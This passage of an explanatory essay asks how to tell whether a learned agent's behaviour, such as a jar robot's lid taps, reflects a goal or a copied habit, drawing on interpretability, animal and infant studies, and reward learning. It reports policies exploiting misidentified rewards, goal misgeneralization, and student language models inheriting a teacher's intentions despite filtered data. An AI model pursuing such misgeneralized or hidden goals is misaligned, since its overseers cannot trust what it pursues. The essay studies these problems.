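Activation patching changes activity inside the network to test how it affects behavior. Suppose the jar robot reaches for the jar when the lamp is on and stays still when it is off. An engineer runs the policy once with the lamp on and once with it off, keeping everything else the same. She then repeats the run with the lamp off, but replaces one layer's activity with that layer's activity from the run with the lamp on. If the robot now reaches for the jar, the layer carries information about the lamp that affects the movement.

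If *M* is a measure of the output, such as the predicted speed of the arm, the effect of layer ℓ is

*M*(lamp off, with layer ℓ copied from lamp on) − *M*(lamp off)

She can also do the reverse by copying activity from the lamp-off run into the lamp-on run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why the direction matters. Suppose two parts of the network carry the lamp's signal, and either is enough to start the arm. Disrupting one part has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either part starts the arm. If the arm needs both signals, disrupting either part stops it, but restoring only one has no effect. An engineer who tests only one direction can therefore miss both parts.

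The result also depends on what replaces a part's activity. Some researchers use zeros or the part's average activity over many inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that both methods push the network too far from any activity it could really have. A large effect might then show only that the replacement disrupted the network. Copying the part's activity from another real input reduces this problem, but the resulting combination may still never occur naturally.

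Later layers may compensate for a disrupted layer and make it seem unimportant. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest this may explain some of their results. Full patching requires a separate run for every layer and position. Estimating the effects from gradients requires only two forward runs and one backward run, but the estimates were unreliable for π0.5.

Even a correct result shows only where a signal acts. The engineer still has to compare success rates with and without the lamp's signal to find out whether the robot would do better without it.

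### Common traps

Sometimes either of two cues is enough to trigger a behavior. If the colleague's computer screen was always on when his lamp was, the robot may move whenever either is on. Switching them off one at a time would then change nothing, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that both are harmless. She has to test all four combinations of lamp and screen, on and off. With ten suspected cues there are too many combinations to test, but she can switch each cue off at random in half the trials, so that any given pair is off together in about a quarter of them.

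A step that helps only in rare situations can also be mistaken for one that does no work. In the first section's example, 2 percent of lids stuck, and the taps raised overall success by only 0.8 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably with randomly chosen jars would take more than 1,000 trials per condition. On stuck lids alone, the taps raised success from 50 to 90 percent, so about 20 trials per condition would be enough. An engineer who suspects that a step has a rare use should therefore create the rare situation deliberately. The demonstrator may remember which situation the step was for.

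An edit can also put the policy in a situation outside its training data, such as gripping an untapped lid. To detect this, the engineer can make a control edit that is just as strange but should be harmless. If painting a black rectangle over the lamp disrupts the robot's behavior, she can paint the same rectangle over a bare patch of wall. Replacing the lit lamp with a picture of the same lamp unlit is better still. For the taps, she could train one policy on demonstrations with and without them, adding an input that specifies which version to perform, so that neither version is new to the policy.

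An action may also have an effect that nobody measures. The taps might reveal a cracked lid, or warn a person nearby that the arm is about to move. A test that records only opened jars would miss both uses. The True-Thinking Score has a similar limit because it is based only on the answer the model gives immediately after a step. For written plans, *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (Noor and Siddiqui, 2026) notes that removing redundant actions can leave less freedom in the order of the remaining steps. Checking only whether the plan reaches its goal would not detect this loss of flexibility.

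Measuring more outcomes helps, but it also produces more false alarms. If an engineer tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5 percent level and the taps affect none of them, she has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference. She should choose the main outcome in advance and confirm any surprise with new trials. Even then, the results show only what an action does. The next section describes further tests for whether it reflects a goal or a habit.

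| Method | Access needed | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an action | Control of the agent's actions; often hundreds of trials | Actions that don't affect measured success | Rare uses and unmeasured effects |
| Setting a cue by hand | Control of the scene or the input | Reliance on that cue | Cues that back each other up |
| Deleting single steps and pairs | A plan with exact rules | Steps removable alone or in pairs | Larger redundant groups |
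| Exact plan reduction | A plan with exact rules; more computing time | All the steps that deletion can save | Shorter plans that use different steps |
| Varying the starting situation | Control over how demonstrations begin; separate input features | Inputs the demonstrator doesn't use | Useless inputs that vary with the task, such as a shadow |
| Blurring random patches | A policy that can run on edited images; a map of irrelevant regions | Parts of the image that affect the next movement | Cues without a location, such as camera angle; effects on success |
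| Activation patching | The network's internal activity | Where in the network a signal acts | Backup pathways, if used in one direction; whether the signal is useful |

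## What useless behaviors reveal about goals

An observer who assumes that an agent acts for reasons will interpret a copied habit as a preference. For example, a robot that taps the lid of every jar seems to want lids tapped. Removing the taps can show that they don't help open jars, but not whether the robot is pursuing anything by tapping. To find out, an experimenter has to obstruct the taps or change the value of their result. Even then, the answer depends on assumptions about how an agent with a goal would behave.

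### Twenty taps and one obstacle

Suppose an observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses: either the robot values tapping for its own sake, or it copied the taps from its demonstrator. She then watches it tap in all twenty episodes. If both hypotheses predict a tap on every lid, both give this result a probability of 1, and Bayes's rule leaves each at 50 percent, however many more taps she sees.

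She then fixes a clear plate over the middle of the lid, where the robot always taps, and leaves the rim free. A robot that valued tapping could tap the rim instead. Suppose it would make such a detour in 80 percent of trials, and a robot that had merely copied the taps would do so in 10 percent, more or less by accident. If three trials pass without a detour, the probability that the robot values tapping is

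0.5 × 0.2³ / (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.9³) = 0.004 / 0.3685 ≈ 1.1%

One trial without a detour lowers the probability to 18 percent, and two lower it to 5 percent. If the robot makes a detour in one of the three trials, the probability is 28 percent.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 80 percent. A robot that learned from narrow recordings may be bad at getting around any obstacle, whatever it values. If it would make a detour only 15 percent of the time even when it valued tapping, three trials without one would leave the probability at 46 percent. The observer can check whether the robot has this limitation by covering the side of the jar that it usually grips. If it doesn't try the other side, she can infer very little from its failure to find another way to tap, and she has some reason to doubt that it is pursuing the open jar.

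The three trials should also differ from one another, because if the robot always responds to the same plate in the same way, three identical trials give her only one observation.

### Changing what the result is worth

A third possibility is that the robot taps because it expects tapping to loosen the lid. Psychologists who study animals test for this kind of expectation with a method called outcome devaluation.

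Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then taught some rats to dislike the earned food and others to dislike the free food. In the final test the lever produced nothing, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing it that they now disliked the food it used to deliver. The rats that disliked the earned food still pressed less than the others. Apparently they had learned which food the lever produced, and pressed less because they no longer liked it.

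Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, calls an action goal-directed if it declines in this test and a habit if it continues. Rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. But in one of Bouton's experiments, rats that earned food only while a tone sounded were still goal-directed after about 1,054. Later experiments suggested why, because rats formed a habit when every tone brought food but not when only half of the tones did. Bouton proposes that an animal pays less attention to an action as its reward becomes more predictable. If people are similar, a person who opens two hundred easy jars in a row to train a robot would probably form a habit, and the demonstrations would record it.

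Together, blocking the taps and devaluing the open jar can separate the three explanations.

| Why the robot taps | If its usual tap is blocked | If nobody wants the jar open |
|---|---|---|
| It values tapping | Finds another way to tap | Keeps tapping |
| It expects tapping to help open the jar | Finds another way to tap | Stops tapping |
| It copied a response to closed lids | Rarely finds another way | Keeps tapping |

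If a robot follows written instructions, an engineer could devalue the open jar by asking the robot to leave the jar closed. The request has to be new to the robot, because if the demonstrator kept her hands still whenever she received it in the training recordings, a clone would stop tapping just by copying her.

Devaluation can also fail without the experimenter noticing. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water, then made them ill once after drinking it. The next day, the rats performed the second action less than a comparison group did, but the first just as often. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness also performed the first action less, so it wasn't a fixed habit. The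 rats seem to have needed to learn that the drink had become unpleasant before they cut back on an action so far from the reward. The robot's taps also come early in its routine, so someone who tested them only once might mistake them for a fixed habit.

Studies of people have had a similar problem. In one well-known experiment, participants who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a food after eating their fill of it, while those with one day of training pressed less. Three later studies failed to reproduce this difference. In two of them, many people kept pressing even after short training, and the researchers concluded that the task formed habits very quickly.

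Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. In their version, with 107 students, one of two rewards became a loss of money. Most participants responded to the change, and the length of training made no difference. Habit-like pressing was more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. Data from the two earlier studies showed the same pattern.

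An engineer should therefore check that the robot responds to the new instruction at all before concluding that its taps are a habit, because some large robot models choose their task mainly from the scene.

### What a demonstrator's circumstances reveal

An observer can sometimes learn about goals without intervening, by noticing what prevented the demonstrator from acting differently. In a 2002 experiment by György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Most infants copied this if the adult's hands were free, but few did if she was holding a blanket around herself. The researchers concluded that infants assess whether an action is rational. By this reasoning, an adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have some reason for doing so, while the blanket is enough to explain why the other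 adult did.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, reproduced the difference but challenged the explanation. 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when she was wrapped in the blanket. But when the adult had already worn the blanket for five minutes of play, 11 of 15 infants copied her, although her hands were just as occupied. Beisert and colleagues concluded that the sight of the blanket had distracted the infants in the original experiment. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* found no significant difference between covered and visible hands, but it tested only 30 children.

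The evidence that infants reason this way is therefore weak, but the reasoning is sound. A robot operator who pauses to let delayed video catch up is acting under a constraint, like the adult whose hands were full. Someone who knew about the delay wouldn't mistake the pauses for a preference, but the recordings used for cloning may not show the delay.

Older children may use other kinds of evidence. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) proposes that children decide what to copy based on how reliably each sequence of actions produces the result and on what the demonstrator knows and intends to teach. For example, suppose a child thinks a tap is equally likely to be necessary or unnecessary, and a successful demonstration always includes it if it is necessary. A knowledgeable teacher includes an unnecessary tap 10 percent of the time, and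 someone who is just experimenting does so 50 percent of the time. After one successful demonstration with a tap, the probability that the tap is necessary is 91 percent if the demonstrator is the teacher and 67 percent if the demonstrator is experimenting. If the child then saw a single success without the tap, both probabilities would fall to zero.

It is unclear how much children depend on such signs of teaching. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* cites one study in which infants copied the head touch more often from an adult who communicated with them, and another in which five-year-olds copied unnecessary actions whether or not the demonstrator was teaching. A cloned policy can't make either inference from the cloning loss alone.

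### Why behavior alone cannot settle the question

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Many assume that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. If demonstrators tap 70 percent of lids, and tapping has no effect on the outcome, such a method will infer that tapping is worth log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 more than not tapping. It has to interpret the habit as a preference because the assumption allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones.

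A program could instead try to infer both the reward and the way the agent falls short of maximizing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior can't determine both. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever process turns a reward into a policy, with all its biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

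*p*(*R*) = π

For any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. The jar robot's behavior is therefore compatible with three very strange accounts, among many others:

- It wants nothing, and its planner produces taps regardless.
- It wants to do exactly what it does at every moment, and its planner is perfectly rational.
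- It wants to avoid everything it does, and its planner always picks the worst action.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, all three accounts are close to the simplest possible, because each needs little more than a description of the policy. Any sensible account also has an opposite of about the same length, with both the reward and the planner reversed. An assistant that acted on the wrong account could do great harm. For any policy it chose, some reward function would make its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

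The proof assumes complete knowledge of the policy, including what the robot does when a plate covers the lid, so the result still holds when the taps are blocked. The earlier calculation reached 1 percent only because it assumed an agent that values tapping will usually find a way around an obstacle. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

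The proof applies only to programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, because the length of a program depends on its language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the strange ones. The theorem is only about behavior, but an engineer also has the recordings and the training loss, which may give her good reason to favor the copying explanation before she runs any test. If she starts with a 10 percent probability that the robot values tapping, three trials without a detour reduce it to about 0.1 percent.

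### Confusion in learned rewards

Developers often train a reward function on people's preferences because they can't write down exactly what they want. The reward function then has the observer's task of working out from examples what makes one piece of behavior better than another. For two recordings *A* and *B*, training adjusts the reward *r* so that

P(*B* preferred to *A*) = exp(*r*(*B*)) / (exp(*r*(*A*)) + exp(*r*(*B*)))

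matches the stated preferences. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 preferences for each task from a known reward, then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new preferences | Success of policy trained on it | Success of policy trained on true reward |
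|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore increased as the signed distance (how far the spoon was in front of the mouth) decreased, when it should have depended on the absolute distance. The two distances are the same until the spoon reaches the mouth. Past it, the signed distance becomes negative, and the learned reward keeps rising as the robot moves the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun.

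These policies failed because of the learned reward, not because reinforcement learning worked badly. That reward gave the spinning policy an average score of 45.0 and the policy that reached the target only 3.4. Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, a 2024 follow-up, treats the problem as causal confusion during reward learning.

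Mistaking a habit for a goal can be worse than copying the habit. A clone taps only about as often as its demonstrators did. But suppose a learned reward gives 1 point for an open jar and 0.85 for each tap, as in the calculation above. A policy that maximizes this reward would keep tapping the same lid until the episode ended, which no demonstrator did.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

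An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always on the right, so running to the right earns the same reward as going for the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* notes that agents can confuse the two. An agent with a misgeneralized goal still acts competently, whereas a causally confused policy often can't do anything useful.

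Tien and colleagues distinguish their own results, in which the learned reward was wrong, from goal misgeneralization. In the 2022 experiments on goal misgeneralization by Lauro Langosco and colleagues and by Rohin Shah and colleagues, the agent learned something else even though the true reward was present throughout training. An engineer therefore can't tell what a trained agent pursues just from knowing the reward.

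Whether "running to the right" counts as a goal depends on how flexible the behavior is. An agent that memorized a sequence of button presses would fail as soon as the layout changed. An agent that got past unfamiliar gaps and enemies and still ended up on the right would be like a robot that found another way to tap when blocked. Some large robot models come close to this when they carry out the task associated with the camera's position instead of the one in the instruction. The blocked trials suggest that the taps are different, because the robot makes no effort to achieve them.

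### Useless actions with a social use

Someone who knows about copied habits can make the opposite mistake of dismissing an action that matters to people. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) defines a silly rule as one that, like many dress codes, brings no direct material benefit to anyone when followed.

"Legible Normativity for AI Alignment: The Value of Silly Rules" takes its main example from arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. The men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They even smoke the feathers, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used 9. A robot that learned which steps make an arrow fly would probably leave out most of this work. But the practices are rules, and people notice when someone breaks them.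 The one man who used bright feathers and made unusually long arrows was mocked and didn't socialize with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules help a group by giving its members information. In their model, people benefit from belonging to a group only if more than half of its members will punish someone who breaks an important rule. Members don't know the true share, so they estimate it from what they see. A silly rule lets them see, with nothing at stake, whether a bystander would punish a violation. If nine rules in ten are silly, a member makes nine such observations for each interaction that carries a real risk.

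In simulated groups of 100, 60 percent of members punished violations. In one version, a shock left members as uncertain about that share as if they had observed only two people. Seeing one bystander fail to punish then lowered a member's estimate of the share from 60 to 40 percent, low enough to make leaving look worthwhile. When 90 percent of rules were silly and took little effort to enforce, about three quarters of the groups survived, with around 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40 percent of members punished violations, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. When members already knew the true share, silly rules had drawbacks but no benefit.

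Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a related effect in agents that learned from reward. Groups of eight agents collected berries, one kind of which poisoned them after a delay of 100 steps. Agents could punish each other, and earned points for punishing any agent that had just eaten a forbidden berry. In some groups only the poisonous berry was forbidden, and in others a harmless one was too.

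Agents with the useless extra rule learned to avoid the poison better and relapsed less often into punishing the innocent. Breaking either rule looked the same to other agents, so the useless rule gave them more practice at enforcing the useful one. But the extra rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, and the researchers supplied the rules. The simulations therefore show how silly rules could be useful, but not that any particular human custom exists for this reason.

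A removal test that checks only whether the arrows work would find the smoked feathers useless. How people react when someone skips a step is a better guide to whether the step is a rule. By this standard, the jar demonstrator's taps are probably not a rule, unless her colleagues object when she leaves them out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against treating every enforced rule as equally important. If a robot can't follow all the rules in an emergency, it should give up the dress code before the speed limit. The models in *NormGym* that learned arbitrary café rules from penalties had no chance to learn which rules matter more, because each test had only one rule.

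### Traits passed from model to model

Language models increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote, so they might inherit those models' habits or even goals. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, argues that this is likely. Companies have a model solve problems, then add its successful answers and reasoning to the training data of its successors. One objection is that text selected for success should contain little of the older model's character.

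The earlier calculation about successful recordings weakens this objection. Selecting for success doesn't change how common a trait is if the trait has no effect on success. How long the trait lasts depends on what else is in the training data. Suppose a phrase appears in 70 percent of a model's answers, and those answers make up 20 percent of the next model's training data. If the phrase appears nowhere else in that data, a successor that only matches frequencies will use it 14 percent of the time. If each later generation also takes a fifth of its data from the one before, the rate falls to 2.8 percent and then to 0.6 percent. In the earlier chain of cloned policies, which had no other data, the expected rate stayed at 70 percent.

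Forethought cites experiments suggesting that a student model inherits more than the frequencies of behaviors in its training data. In one, a student acquired its teacher's intentions even though the researchers had removed every case in which the teacher acted on them. In another, a student picked up its teacher's preference even though other models had filtered the data for signs of it. Forethought's explanation is that a model trained on certain answers learns to be the kind of character who would give them. Models may also pick up traits from what people write about AI online, though later training removes most of this effect.

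These experiments make it plausible that students inherit traits from their teachers, but an inherited trait could be either a goal or a leftover of imitation. The word "wait", which models learn mainly by imitation, looks like a leftover, whether or not it is useful. A student that expresses its teacher's intentions might pursue them, or it might only reproduce the reasoning that usually came before the deleted actions. Forethought expects that developers can easily change specific, noticeable behaviors by training on counterexamples, but that broad attitudes and goals will be harder to change quickly.

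Some traits persist for other reasons. Forethought points out that users and software come to depend on a model's behavior, and that companies are reluctant to rewrite the documents describing how their models should act. A trait that developers keep because customers expect it is neither superstitious nor vestigial, since it still has a function for them.

Researchers could apply the blocked-tap test to a student model that has inherited its teacher's preference for a particular software library. They could give it programming tasks in which that library is missing and an equally good one is available. A student with only a verbal habit should use the other library, while one that pursues the preference might install the missing library without being asked, or write extra code to imitate it. Testing a second student, trained on answers from a teacher without the preference, would show how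 often models take such steps anyway.
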